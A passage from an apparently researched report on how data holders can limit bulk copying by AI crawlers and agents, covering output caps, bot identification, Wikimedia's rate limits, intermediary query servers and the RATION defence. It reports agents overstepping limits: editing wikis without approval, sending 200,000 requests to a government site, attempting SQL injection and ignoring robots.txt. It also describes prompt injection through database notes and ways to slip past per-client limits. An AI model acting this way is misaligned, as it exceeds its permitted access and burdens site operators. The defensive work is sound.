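Lossless compression of the output therefore offsets most of what an intruder gains at 16 times, but much less at 100 times. It also requires the sender and receiver to run the same model and get exactly the same probabilities from it, and small numerical differences between computers can make a message unreadable. When Rinberg and colleagues had a model rewrite several answers to the same problem, the most compressible rewrite was about as accurate as one picked at random. This comparison is between the rewrites, not with the longer originals, and they did not check whether the shorter answers were as clear or as useful for teaching.

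Another experiment used a much more restrictive arrangement, in which the large model sends out only yes or no. A small model outside the cap drafts an answer, asks the large model ten questions about it and then revises the draft. The ten replies total ten bits, between 0.06% and 0.4% of the size of a full response from the large model. Of the problems that the large model could solve and the small one could not solve alone, this method corrected 23% to 72% on the easier tests and 7% to 38% on the harder ones.

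Much of that improvement didn't depend on the large model's knowledge. In a set of school mathematics questions, the small model corrected 19% of such problems by answering its own questions and 23% with the large model's help. On problems from a mathematics competition, it did slightly better alone. In the main experiment, the large model could also see the correct solution while answering, which it couldn't do with a real user's question. The method shows how small an output channel can be, but a developer who relied on it today would give users considerably worse answers.

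Legitimate output can also grow. Brown and colleagues assume that someone who uses a model only for text receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kB. Half an hour of generated speech takes several megabytes, over a hundred times as much. A developer that adds speech to its service must either set a far higher cap or convert text to speech outside the protected system.

### Where a cap works

A cap can protect large files that are rarely sent out, but it does little for small files that are sent often. An archive might hold 50 TB of high-resolution scans but show the public small versions, which account for 20 GB of traffic a day. If it caps outgoing data at 40 GB a day, an extractor could take the remaining 20 GB and would need 2,500 days to copy the original scans. If the small versions total 500 GB, copying them would take only 25 days.

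Caps also suit a closed working environment, where an AI agent can search the data freely but send out very little. For an agent working on the example database in such an environment, a cap of 1 MB a day leaves room for a report of several hundred pages. Copying all 20 GB would take about 55 years, or five and a half if the agent compressed the records to a tenth of their size. Checking the output is also quicker when there is so little of it.

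However, the cap has to cover all the agents together, because separate allowances have the same weakness as per-client limits. If each of the database's 10,000 users had an agent with its own allowance of 1 MB a day, the agents could together send out 10 GB a day, and someone who controlled them all could copy the database in two days.

A cap does little to protect a small or heavily used database. The 20 GB example database is small compared with its daily traffic, and text compresses well. Rinberg and colleagues cite compression to about a third of the original size with gzip and a tenth with methods based on language models. An intruder inside the server could compress the records before sending them out, cutting the time needed to extract the database from 20 days to about a week with gzip or two days with a language model. An ordinary client can't do this, because the server decides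 what form the records leave in. Compressing legitimate traffic helps a developer protect model weights, but it doesn't give a data holder the same advantage, because the users' records and the stolen ones shrink by the same proportion.

Weights and databases also differ in how useful a partial copy is. Brown and colleagues assume that an incomplete set of weights is worth far less than a complete one, so a defender who interrupts the transfer on the last day has prevented most of the harm. Someone who has copied half of a database can use those records immediately. With 1 GB a day to spare, an extractor that needs a tenth of the example database to train a model would have it in two days. If the dangerous part of a collection of virus measurements were only 1,000 records, or 2 MB, copying it would take under three minutes.

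## Identifying the client: declarations, keys, signatures and tests

A limit on each client works only if the server can tell which requests come from the same client, because an extractor with 1,000 identities can copy a database 1,000 times as fast as with one. Identification therefore has to make a second identity hard to obtain without turning away the readers the data holder wants. Methods range in strength from accepting whatever the client declares to requiring proof of who a person is.

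### Declared names and robots.txt

Since 1994, websites have used a text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may visit. The file lists crawlers by their user agent strings, along with the paths each should avoid, so a museum can ask a training crawler to stay away and still admit a search engine. Some files also include an instruction to pause between requests, though not every crawler supports it. The crawler has to read the file and apply the rules itself.

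The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, advises crawler operators to put their identity, purpose and contact details in the user agent string. A site owner can then ask an operator to slow down instead of blocking the crawler.

A crawler can declare any name, because the name is only text. It can present itself as an ordinary browser or use the name of a crawler that the site allows. Site owners can detect the second kind of false name if the real operator publishes the internet addresses it uses. Romm and Hufnagel, in *To build a better Internet in the age of AI*, written for Cloudflare some time after July 2025, reported that OpenAI published these addresses for its training crawler, while Anthropic published only a name and xAI's bot did not identify itself. Cloudflare sells bot verification, so it has an interest in showing that names are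 unreliable.

### Addresses, accounts and verified people

A server can see a client's internet address without the client's cooperation. Addresses are harder to fake than names because the server sends its reply to the address, so a client that gave a false one would not receive the data.

When websites began to limit requests from data centres, crawler operators turned to residential proxies, companies that sell access to people's home and mobile connections. The Wikimedia Foundation says these networks can span hundreds of millions of IP addresses. A site that blocks one of these addresses may also block the household that uses it. Address limits also cause trouble for people who share an address, such as users of the same virtual private network (VPN), a service that hides its users' own addresses. Mozilla's *pact anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) describes how shoppers who use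 a VPN, and readers who open a news site in a private window, run into registration walls and block pages.

The effort needed to get a second account key depends on what the data holder asks for at registration. Creating an email address takes a minute, whereas providing a payment card or passing a manual review takes more effort. Wikimedia's engineers have considered basing limits partly on an account's standing, such as the editing rights that volunteers grant to trusted contributors. An extractor would have to make useful edits for months to earn several such accounts.

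Accounts exclude people who want to read anonymously, since the data holder can record what each person looks at. The data holder must also issue keys, monitor their use and replace any that leak, which is a lot of work for a small site.

A data holder can also ask for an identity document, or for a university to confirm that someone works there. Anyone who wants a second identity then needs another person or an accomplice at an institution. Holders of sensitive biological data may also review the research itself. Institutional checks shut out researchers who have no institution to vouch for them, and none of these checks stops a thief from using a stolen login to pass as the verified person.

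### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposed way for a bot to prove which company or developer runs it. The operator creates two matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other on its website. For each request, the bot uses the secret key to compute a signature, a number that depends on details such as the name of the site it is visiting and the time. That site fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches. An impostor can copy the bot's user agent string but can't produce a valid signature without the secret key.

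The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working group on the method. The group's charter, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, covers search and training crawlers, web archives, and agents that fetch pages for a user. It excludes the identity of that user, any vocabulary for a bot's purpose, and any rating of a bot's behaviour. It also excludes APIs and other content not meant for people, so the standard is aimed at the example database's web pages and not at the API that most agents would query.

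A signature therefore lets a site count one operator's requests together, even if they come from thousands of addresses, but it doesn't show that the operator is honest. Anyone with a domain name can create new keys, so a second signed identity costs about as much as a second domain. The site gains more if it gives unknown signers a low limit and raises it for those that have behaved well. According to the IETF's minutes (2025), Martin Thomson described the purpose similarly at the group's November 2025 meeting, as reputation and the ability to offer bots better service. Others at the meeting asked the group to define the problem before discussing solutions. Jonathan Hoyland warned of impersonation, since anyone can publish someone else's public key at their own address.

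OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was already signing its requests when Romm and Hufnagel wrote, but the standard has taken longer. Although the group had planned to submit its specifications for approval in April 2026, the IETF (2026) agenda for July still included 40 minutes to discuss the signature draft.

### Tests that charge for each visit

Some sites make each visit take effort instead of trying to identify the client. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easier for people than for programs, such as picking out the pictures that contain a bus. It becomes less useful as AI systems get better at recognising images, and an extractor can pay people to solve the puzzles. Picture puzzles also exclude blind readers unless the site offers an alternative. An agent working for a legitimate user may have to stop and ask the user to solve the puzzle.

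A proof-of-work page gives the visitor's computer a task. The server sends a random string, and the browser has to find a number that, when combined with the string and run through a hash function, produces a result starting with a set number of zero bits, such as 20. No shortcut is known, so the browser tries one number after another. With 20 zero bits, this takes about a million (2^20) attempts on average, or two seconds at half a million attempts a second. The server checks the answer with a single calculation. Each additional zero bit doubles the browser's average work.

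Suppose the example database requires two seconds of processor work for every record. Copying all 10 million records would take 5,556 hours of processor time, which would cost about $111 at a rental price of 2 cents an hour. The 10,000 ordinary users, who read 500,000 records a day, would together wait 278 hours every day, and those with old phones would wait longest. In 20 days these users would use as much processor time as the extractor needs to copy the entire database.

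A site can let one solution cover many pages to reduce the burden on its users. If a solution covers 1,000 records, the extractor needs only 10,000 solutions, which cost about 11 cents. Careless crawlers that send each request from a new address still have to solve the task every time. Proof of work is therefore better at slowing them down than at protecting a valuable collection. EFF warns that CAPTCHAs and proof of work both have drawbacks for privacy and usability, and advises site owners to think carefully before using them.

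### Wikimedia's limits in 2026

The Wikimedia Foundation gives its content away, so its measures are an unusually clear test of whether identifying clients can protect servers without restricting reuse. Bots had increased its bandwidth use by 50% since the start of 2024. At the end of 2025, about 33% of requests to its APIs were automated and came from clients that had not logged in, according to the foundation's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits*.

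On 2 March 2026 the Foundation announced limits across all its projects, in a message reproduced in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026). It planned to limit anonymous clients in March and to set higher limits for identified clients in April. Clients that identify themselves more strongly may make more requests. In March the Foundation listed the following limits, which it described as experimental. The last two columns apply them to the example database, assuming one record per request.

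| Client | Requests an hour | Full copy with one identity | Identities needed for a copy in 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known only by its address | 500 | 833 days | 84 |
| Browser, not logged in | 1,000 | 417 days | 42 |
| Bot, logged in | 10,000 | 42 days | 5 |

An extractor can get as much data through one account as through 20 addresses. The higher limit for accounts therefore helps the data holder only if an account costs more than 20 addresses, or if the holder can close extractors' accounts faster than they open new ones.

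The Foundation exempts bots that the volunteer community has approved, clients it knows well, and tools that run on its own cloud servers. Everyone else has a reason to log in. This reverses the Foundation's earlier advice that bots stay logged out so that its caches could answer more of their requests.

The Foundation switched on the first limits on 12 March. The next day, a volunteer who had made more than 100,000 edits a month for three years wrote that two tools for describing images had effectively stopped working. Kinzler (2026), an engineer at the Foundation, replied that the Foundation didn't want to break such tools but couldn't distinguish them from commercial scrapers. He suggested that the tools ask their users to log in, or move to the Foundation's servers. *Wikidata reconciliation service changes / Wikimedia rate limits*, a forum discussion, describes the move to those servers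 of a service that matches names in people's own data with entries in Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts. Anyone who uses that service now shares its exemption from the limits, so its operators may need to set their own.

Bots that control many addresses keep an advantage under the scheme. Lavagetto (2026), another Wikimedia engineer, raised this as an inequality in April, when colleagues discussed counting well-behaved bots by address. Crossref, which keeps records of scholarly publications, had a similar problem with a few users who sent large volumes of complex requests from several addresses. In July it began to set different limits for different types of request, according to Crossref's *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* (2026). This lets it slow complex requests without slowing simple lookups.

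In March the Foundation wrote that it was "blocking or throttling about 25% of all automated requests" from crawlers that don't follow its policies, up to billions a day. This could mean a quarter of all automated traffic or a quarter of the traffic from crawlers that break the rules. Under the second reading, three quarters of the unwanted requests still get through. The Foundation expected the share to rise as its detection improved.

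In October, the Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) reported that agents the Foundation believes OpenAI operated had sent millions of API requests, crawled millions of pages and run hundreds of thousands of queries on Wikidata's query service. This traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of that service in May. The Foundation doesn't report how many addresses or accounts the agents used, so it's unclear whether the new limits slowed them. It also doesn't update the 33% or 25% figures.

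The agents also tried to make two of Wikimedia's tools, a public notepad and a citation tool, fetch data from other websites. The attempts on the notepad failed. If they had succeeded, the requests would have come from Wikimedia's addresses, and the other websites might have trusted them. The Foundation stressed that it was hard to work out who was behind the activity, and asked AI companies to make their systems easy for non-profit sites to identify.

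### Two proposals for agents

Sites often block agents because they can't tell an agent looking up a page for a subscriber from one copying the site. In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (June 2026) propose that sites limit agents according to their purpose and login instead of blocking them. They argue that an agent should have the same access as the person it represents. A subscriber's agent could read what the subscriber has paid for, but a company would need a licence to collect training data, which no individual reader does.

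Under the proposal, each request states which agent sent it, what kind of user it represents and its purpose, such as personal use, research or training. A signature protects the agent's name against impostors. For subscribers, the request also carries a token linked to their account. The token names the agent that may use it and the permitted uses, and the subscriber can revoke it. In the university example, these tokens would let the data holder set a limit for each student even though all the requests pass through the university's agent.

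The site publishes its terms in a file called agents.txt. In Bandara and colleagues' example, a personal agent that hasn't logged in may read 100,000 tokens of text a day. That is about 200 records from the example database, four times what an ordinary user reads. At that rate, one agent would need 137 years to copy everything. But the same example gives subscribers' agents unlimited access, so someone with one stolen subscription could copy the whole database. To prevent this, the data holder would have to cap subscribers as well.

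Bandara and colleagues say that servers can automatically apply the rules in agents.txt to the purpose stated in each request, so the file is not an honour system like robots.txt. However, the agent's operator supplies that purpose. A signature can prove that a certain company sent a request marked "personal use", but not that the company won't train a model on the page. An operator can also claim to represent 1,000 anonymous people when it represents none. The site has to trust that claim unless it counts all of the operator's requests together.

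The other proposal, *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, January 2026), concerns what an agent does on a page. It suggests that each site publish a file called agent-permissions.json. One rule might allow an agent to press the "Post" button at most 10 times an hour, and another might require it to ask a person before following links. Software that controls the agent's browser can check such rules before each click. The file can also contain instructions in ordinary language, which the agent's model has to interpret, and can direct agents to an API.

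Marro and colleagues acknowledge that the file can't force anyone to comply, but argue that it would help site owners focus on blocking agents that break the rules instead of all agents. Against bulk extraction, the file has the same weakness as any per-client limit, because every agent would keep its own count.

Both proposals depend on agents complying, and the evidence from robots.txt is mixed. Marro and colleagues note that the major search engines have consistently followed it, but that scrapers, which aim to collect as much data as possible, often ignore it. They suspect many agents would follow a permission file too. Search engines probably comply because they rely on sites wanting to appear in their results, whereas a scraper may never need a site's cooperation again. Marro and colleagues wrote software to read and create permission files, but they report no measurements of how often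 agents obey them.

Wikimedia's 25% is a rough sign of how common rule-breaking is, but it isn't a compliance rate for robots.txt, because it counts requests that Wikimedia stopped under a policy that also covers request rates, and it misses bots that pass as people. Agents that Wikimedia attributes to OpenAI edited its wikis without seeking the approval that its rules require for bots. OpenAI has described such agents as behaving unpredictably, so they may be a poor guide to how its ordinary products behave. They do show that a site can rely on an operator's promise to follow its rules only to the extent that the operator controls its agents.

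### The open-access objection

In June 2026, EFF objected to the part of Web Bot Auth that would let sites identify bots cryptographically. EFF supports protecting sites from excessive traffic, but it worries that a site that can verify bots could admit only those on an approved list and charge for a place on it. Researchers, archivists and start-ups that can't pay would lose access. Journalists investigating a government and people with disabilities who rely on software to read pages for them might lose it too.

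Large AI companies can afford the licences and the engineers, so strict identification may strengthen their position. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon already pay for access to Wikimedia's data. *Mining the commons* acknowledges that such deals can look like simple cost recovery, but describes them as uncomfortably close to enclosure, the fencing off of a shared resource for private gain.

Data holders reply that unlimited automated access can also close a site, because overload shuts out human readers and forces the owner to pay for extra capacity. EFF accepts much of this and has warned that some sites may shut down rather than bear the load.

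The objection is much stronger against a site that demands identification before showing any page than against one that demands it only from heavy users. A blind person's screen reader reads about as much as a sighted person would, so it can stay within a limit set for anonymous users. An independent researcher who needs 2 million records would exceed that limit and need a free account or a bulk file.

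Because the anonymous limit applies to each address, an extractor can again get around it by renting more addresses. Suppose people without accounts read 100,000 records a day from the example database. The data holder could limit each address to 200 records a day and cap all anonymous reading at 150,000. An extractor could then take only about 50,000 records a day without displacing other readers, however many addresses it had, and would need 200 days for a full copy. But it could also flood the anonymous service and use up the whole allowance. This would lock out people who couldn't or wouldn't identify themselves, though it wouldn't affect people with accounts.

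Anonymous credentials could ease this conflict. An organisation that already knows a user issues them a fixed number of digital tokens a day, and the user submits one with each request. The cryptography lets a site check that a token is genuine without learning who holds it or linking it to earlier visits. An extractor would need tokens issued to many people, and renting more IP addresses wouldn't help. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* describes such a system, which Mozilla is working on with Cloudflare and other browser makers. A separate IETF draft applies the idea to bots, but includes a warning that it has not yet had significant security analysis. Both approaches need someone to decide who receives tokens, and would still shut out a researcher or archivist whom no issuer recognises.

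## Intermediary servers: answering the end user without handing over the database

A client that has identified itself can still request anything its account may read. A data holder can prevent this by having end users and agents connect to an intermediary server instead of the database. The server holds the only key to the database and returns only what each request needs. Anyone trying to extract data is then limited to the requests the server accepts.

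In *Why Your Database MCP Should Never Talk to Your Database*, Raj (2026), of the US cable company Comcast, warns that when agents connect directly to a database, they all share the same password, the database runs whatever query the model writes, and nothing limits or records the traffic. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard through which agents call tools. Raj's design puts two servers between the agents and the database. A proxy checks identity and permissions, and a query service fetches the data. Only the query service connects to the database. Raj reports no measurements of how well the design works.

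### One request, step by step

Suppose the example database is a catalogue of 10 million manuscripts. Each record gives the composer, title, date and present location, and some also contain a private owner's address, which is confidential. A student asks the university's agent which of Schubert's manuscripts are in Vienna.

The server first has to find out who is asking. In Raj's design, the agent sends a signed token with each call, and the proxy checks it. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that many data agents, which are AI agents that analyse databases, instead connect through one shared account that can read far more than most users are allowed to. The database then can't tell one user from another, so it can't apply a rule or a budget to the student. Even a valid token only proves that someone has the student's login.

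Next the server matches the request to a permitted query. Raj's agent fills in a form instead of writing a database command. It enters the name of the database, the table (a grid with one record per row and one field per column), the columns it wants, some filters and a maximum number of rows. The proxy adds the list of tables that the user may read, and the query service refuses any other. The risk is that no permitted query fits the question. If the student asks which manuscripts were in Vienna in 1900 and the server only offers present locations, the agent may choose the nearest permitted query and present the result as the answer.

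The query service then builds the command from a template and passes "Schubert" and "Vienna" to the database separately, so that the database can only treat them as values. Otherwise, an attacker could type a command in place of a name and the database might run it, an attack called SQL injection. Passing values separately doesn't prevent overly broad queries. A filter for manuscripts dated after the year 1 would match nearly the whole catalogue, so the data holder also needs rules about values, such as requiring a composer's name.

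Raj's sample request has a limit of 100 rows. At that size, 100,000 requests would return the whole catalogue, so the row cap hinders an extractor only if the server also counts the requests together. A cap can also cause wrong answers. If 340 manuscripts match and the server returns 100 without indicating that there are more, the agent may tell the student that Vienna has 100.

The intermediary server has to remove protected fields before it replies. The simplest way is to leave the owner's address out of the template. Raj adds a scan with Presidio, a Microsoft tool that looks for more than 50 kinds of personal data and replaces each with a placeholder. The scan might catch an address that a cataloguer typed into a notes field, but it can also remove what the user needs. In Raj's example, the policy lets an analyst read customers' email addresses, but the scan then blanks them, so the analyst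 would apparently receive a column of placeholders. With the same settings, the scan might blank Schubert's name in replies from the manuscript catalogue.

Then the server counts the query against the query budget. Raj describes rate limits in both servers, including one on how fast anyone may query a particular table, but no limit on a user's total, so a data holder worried about copying would have to add one. Suppose the student has 100 records left and the server checks the budget, runs the query and deducts the records afterwards. An agent that sends 50 requests for 100 records each at the same moment could pass every check and collect 5,000 records. The server should therefore reserve the maximum number of records the query could return before running it, then restore what the query didn't use.

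Raj's server logs the user, the time and the results of every query. Ordinary reading of the example database would add 1 GB a day to such a log, which gradually becomes a second copy of the collection and needs the same protection as the original. The data holder could instead store only the record numbers, which take up about 2 MB a day at four bytes each and still identify which records each user has seen.

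Finally the records go to the agent, whose model writes the answer. After that, the data holder can't stop the agent from storing them or its developer from logging them. The records can also contain malicious instructions to the agent. Wang and colleagues give the example of a note in a table with an instruction to export the full list of customer contacts. An agent with a direct connection to the database might do so, but an agent behind an intermediary can only send permitted queries, each of which counts against the student's budget.

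### Fixed functions and free queries

Raj's form is a compromise between two ways of requesting data. In the stricter one, the server offers only fixed functions, such as "find manuscripts by composer and city". The database company RavenDB takes this approach, as its *AI agents* explains. The model can't reach the database and can only request read-only queries that an administrator has allowed. The administrator can also use parameters to narrow a query, for example to one customer's orders.

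In the freer design, the model writes the whole query. This suits questions nobody anticipated, and it can reduce the amount of data that leaves the database. Suppose the student asks how many manuscripts survive from each decade in each country. A free query can count them inside the database and return a few hundred numbers. If the server offers only a lookup function, the agent has to fetch all the records and count them itself. A data holder who chooses fixed functions should therefore include some that count and average.

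Free-form queries are harder to control. Wang and colleagues tested four open-source data agents and two commercial ones, Databricks Genie and the agent for Google's BigQuery. They devised 14 kinds of attack, generated 25 versions of each from real database structures, and ran 3,075 tests. Some attacks tried to make the agent waste resources without breaking any rule, and the team counted these as successful if the request used more than five times the tokens or time of a comparable harmless one.

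| Attack | Four open-source agents | Databricks | BigQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One very costly query | 4% to 60% | 24% | 12% |
| Many unproductive lines of search | 4% to 68% | 76% | 16% |
| A search that repeats itself | 0% to 56% | 80% | 0% |

Each percentage for a single system is based on 25 tests, so 4% is one success. Most of the lowest figures for the open-source agents come from one that often failed to connect to the database, so they are little evidence of a working defence.

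In one case, an agent ran a query that paired every row of a 13.8-million-row table with every row of another the same size, which makes about 190 trillion pairs. The software had no way to cancel the query, and the agent stopped responding for 30 minutes. Fixed functions largely prevent this, because the data holder can measure how much computation each one needs before offering it. For free-form queries, a time limit like the one in Raj's design at least stops them from running indefinitely.

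Chains of queries that each use few resources are the more relevant weakness for bulk extraction, because each query passes any check applied to it alone. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks for all the transactions that someone might have to check and tells the agent to continue until it has overlooked none. The agent loosens its criteria and searches again, with no rule for stopping. Fixed functions don't prevent this, since an agent can call the same function 100,000 times. When Wang and colleagues changed the language model in one of the open-source systems, the success rate of the repeating search fell from 56% to between 0% and 8%, but a data holder usually can't choose which model a visitor's agent uses.

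These tests measured wasted resources, and nobody tried to copy a whole database. But Wang and colleagues found that the systems checked each query separately, without tracking what a user had learned over a session. This gap could also help someone rebuild protected records from permitted answers.

### Limits taken from the user's request

A limit on a chain of queries should stop a runaway agent without interrupting a long job that the user wanted. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) derives the limit from what the user asked for. Most of the team works at the AI company Perplexity, so this is a developer's approach to controlling agents.

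Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and turns any restrictions in it into rules. A rule can fix a value, such as the address that may receive an email. It can also limit a single action, such as a transfer to $200, or a total, such as three emails. RATION also uses records of similar tasks, which show which tools the agent used, how many calls it made, how many of those calls changed something or contacted a third party, and how many tokens it used. For each of the three counts, it sets a threshold at the level that 95% of the earlier runs stayed within.

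Ordinary software, without a language model, then checks every tool call before it runs. It blocks a call that breaks one of the user's rules or uses a tool that doesn't appear in similar tasks. If a call would exceed a threshold, the software holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider and raises the threshold by half. If the agent proposes the call again, it can continue.

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks of simulated tasks and compared it with 13 other defences. Attackers hid instructions in the material the agent would read, and an attack succeeded if the agent did what the attacker wanted. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without any defence, then with RATION.

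| Benchmark | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

Some other defences stopped more attacks on DTap and AgentDyn, but they also prevented much of the legitimate work. One defence, which restricts the tools available to the agent, cut the attack success rate on DTap to 11.2%, but the agent completed only 27.3% of its tasks under attack.

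Limits on single calls accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. On AgentDyn, the user's rules for single calls cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 22.4%. The user's totals then lowered it to 9.1%, the list of expected tools to 5.9%, and the thresholds from earlier runs to 1.4%. In the part of DTap that simulates a telephone company, the thresholds did not change the success rate. When attackers could adapt their instructions to RATION over up to 200 attempts, their success rate there rose from 6.4% to 15.7%. All of those successes involved altering the descriptions of the agent's tools, and restoring the original descriptions cut the rate to 1.2%.

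In another test, Du and colleagues gave an agent 18 web tasks in which the site refused its requests for exceeding a rate limit, and 12 in which the page was missing. Without a defence, the agent did something unsafe in two of the 18 rate-limit tasks and ten of the 12 missing-page tasks, typically by exploring parts of the site that the user hadn't mentioned. With RATION, it did nothing unsafe in any of the tasks. The samples are small, and a language model judged what was unsafe, but the results suggest that refusing an agent's requests can sometimes cause more traffic.

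RATION could limit how much an agent reads. If the student said "use no more than 500 records", the software could add up the row limits in the agent's queries, allow five queries of 100 rows and block the sixth. But this works only if the student sets a limit, because none of RATION's standard thresholds counts records. RATION also treats the user as trusted, so it wouldn't stop a user who asks for the entire catalogue.

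The thresholds also don't act as a query budget. If similar tasks rarely needed more than 20 calls, the limit would start at 20 and rise to 30 after the first interruption and 45 after the second. After 22 interruptions, it would exceed the 100,000 calls needed to copy the example database at 100 records a call. Someone deliberately copying the database would tell the agent to continue each time. The data holder still needs to count calls itself, on a server that the user can't instruct.

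### Who runs the server

A data holder that runs the intermediary knows which fields are sensitive and can test each function. It can also count the distinct records that each user has received and refuse a request before any data leaves. But it has to pay to build and maintain the server, which a small museum may not be able to afford. It also sees only the queries, not the question that prompted them.

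An AI developer can see which of its users asked each question. If one person splits a copying job among 50 conversations, the developer can connect them, while the data holder may see what look like 50 unrelated visitors. The developer can also count all its agents' requests to a site, even when they come from thousands of IP addresses, and stop them at an agreed number. If 2,000 users ask about the same 100 manuscripts in one day, the developer can fetch the 100 records once, store them briefly and answer everyone from the stored copies.

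OpenAI has published little about how many requests its agents send. Its publications mostly cover which sites the agents visit and what happens to the content. *Agent internet access* describes a setting for OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, that lets customers turn internet access off or restrict it to a list of domains. An agent allowed to visit a site could still read all of it. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, published on 30 October 2026, OpenAI promised to honour a common signal in robots.txt about training, which it expected to implement in the coming months. The signal covers the use of content, so it wouldn't restrict an agent that reads the same pages to answer a question.

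OpenAI has done more to separate its training from live websites. In October, the Israeli news site ynet reported that the company was training its advanced models in a closed environment with saved copies of web pages, after a series of incidents with its agents. OpenAI conceded that it couldn't yet disconnect the infrastructure from the internet completely. With saved pages, a million training runs can cause no more traffic to the sites than one. But the developer needs a large stored collection, which some data holders object to.

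Better information about which pages are worth fetching could also spare websites some visits. Cloudflare has tried passing such signals from its network to OpenAI. *ChatGPT Search Can Draw On More Pages After A Cloudflare Pilot* (Southern, 2026) reports that Cloudflare credits the signals with helping OpenAI index hundreds of millions of new pages. That is a gain in coverage for OpenAI's search, but it doesn't show that the sites received fewer requests.

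None of these measures caps the total number of requests that a developer's agents can send to one site. Data holders might want such a cap. In June 2026, AI agents looking for school statistics sent more than 200,000 requests in a day to a US Department of Education website, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026). The research lab Transluce, which discovered the traffic, thought the agents were trying to answer a question from a published benchmark. At one record per request, 50 questions pursued this way would take enough requests to copy the example database.

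The agents also attempted an SQL injection, which failed. Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempt to OpenAI, although the tactics resembled activity that others had traced to the company. In Transluce's report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that agents had sometimes violated sites' explicit usage policies, but found no case of agents obtaining non-public information.

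Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of the agent activity it has reviewed was routine research on public web pages. This may well be true, but a data holder cannot check it, or check any limit that a developer applies on its own servers. If the developer signs its agents' requests, the data holder can at least verify the total and refuse any requests beyond the agreed number.

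### Fetching a page for one user

Each fetch by a developer's agents may serve a different person, which gives the developer a reason to resist limits on their combined traffic. In Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI*, the writer describes giving an editing tool an article's list of sources to check the facts. The tool won't read some news sites, apparently because of publishers' lawsuits, even though the writer isn't training anything on their articles. The writer accepts that sites may block crawlers that collect training data, but argues that a tool should be able to read any public page a person points it at, as a browser or a blind reader's screen reader can.

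Techdirt made this argument in response to Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, used robots.txt to tell all bots to stay away, and then asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity answered with details of their contents, which Cloudflare regarded as evasion. Techdirt saw the test as a user asking about a particular site and getting an answer, which robots.txt was never meant to prevent. OpenAI seems to take a similar view, since it has dropped its commitment to follow robots.txt when ChatGPT fetches a page at a user's request, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*.

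Websites and courts haven't settled whether AI agents may access sites on users' behalf. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that Amazon is fighting Perplexity over a browser that shops for users. A US appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in August 2026, but the dispute continues. Since 15 September, sites that newly join Cloudflare have by default blocked both training crawlers and users' agents on pages with advertisements. Some blocking is unrelated to copying. JPMorgan Chase blocks certain agents because they log in with customers' passwords, and other sites stop agents by accident with tests meant for bots.

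For bulk extraction, Techdirt's comparison holds as long as the agent reads about as much as a person would and nobody collects the results. Checking 20 sources for an article is well within what a person would read, but sending 200,000 requests to answer one question is not, even if a person asked it.

Collection through an assistant is harder to see. A browser leaves a copy of a record only on its user's own computer, but an assistant's company can keep the records it handles for all its users. If everyone who uses the example database did their ordinary reading through one company's assistant, that company would handle as many records in 20 days as the database contains. Popular records would recur, so it wouldn't have a full copy, but if it kept everything, it could accumulate a large part of the collection without any user having asked for much.

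Developers who pool requests reduce the load on the data holder's server, but they have to keep records that one user fetched and give them to others, which a browser doesn't do. A data holder concerned only about load should welcome this. One that sells its data could reasonably treat separate fetches like browser visits if the developer deletes the records after answering, and require a licence for anything the developer stores for other users. It would have to rely on a contract or an audit to check that records are deleted, because it can't tell from its own logs what happens to them after delivery.

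### Privacy, outages and market power

An intermediary sees every query, and queries can be more sensitive than the data. A company's searches in a public database of chemical compounds might reveal what drug it is developing, and someone's searches in a medical library might reveal an illness. The server needs to link queries to users to count them against each user's budget, so it can't discard their identities. It could delete the search terms after a few days and keep only the number of records counted against each budget, but investigators would then have less evidence if they later suspected copying.

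Since all requests pass through the intermediary, its failure cuts everyone off. Raj runs copies of both servers in three regions, which protects against the loss of one data centre but not against a faulty rule that reaches every copy. The intermediary also stores the passwords for the databases behind it. Raj encrypts them, but an intruder who controls the query service could read the data regardless of users' budgets. The only remaining obstacle would then be a cap on outgoing data, enforced by separate equipment.

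The operator of a widely used intermediary also decides whose data people can reach through it. OpenAI runs a safety check called Aura that can stop ChatGPT's agents from opening a website. In *OpenAI's Aura Safety Check Can Block Your Site From ChatGPT Browsing*, Taylor (2026) advises owners of blocked sites to gather logs and test results to support a request for review. Such a check can protect users from malicious pages, but a legitimate site blocked by mistake could lose much of its audience, and its owner depends on OpenAI to correct the error.

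An intermediary that collects payments can gain similar power over readers. Techdirt warns that organisations that collect licence fees for many owners have a long history of corruption. Like EFF, it fears that only those who can pay will have access. Data holders can avoid depending on such an organisation by running their own servers, but readers then have to deal with thousands of servers, each with its own functions and accounts.

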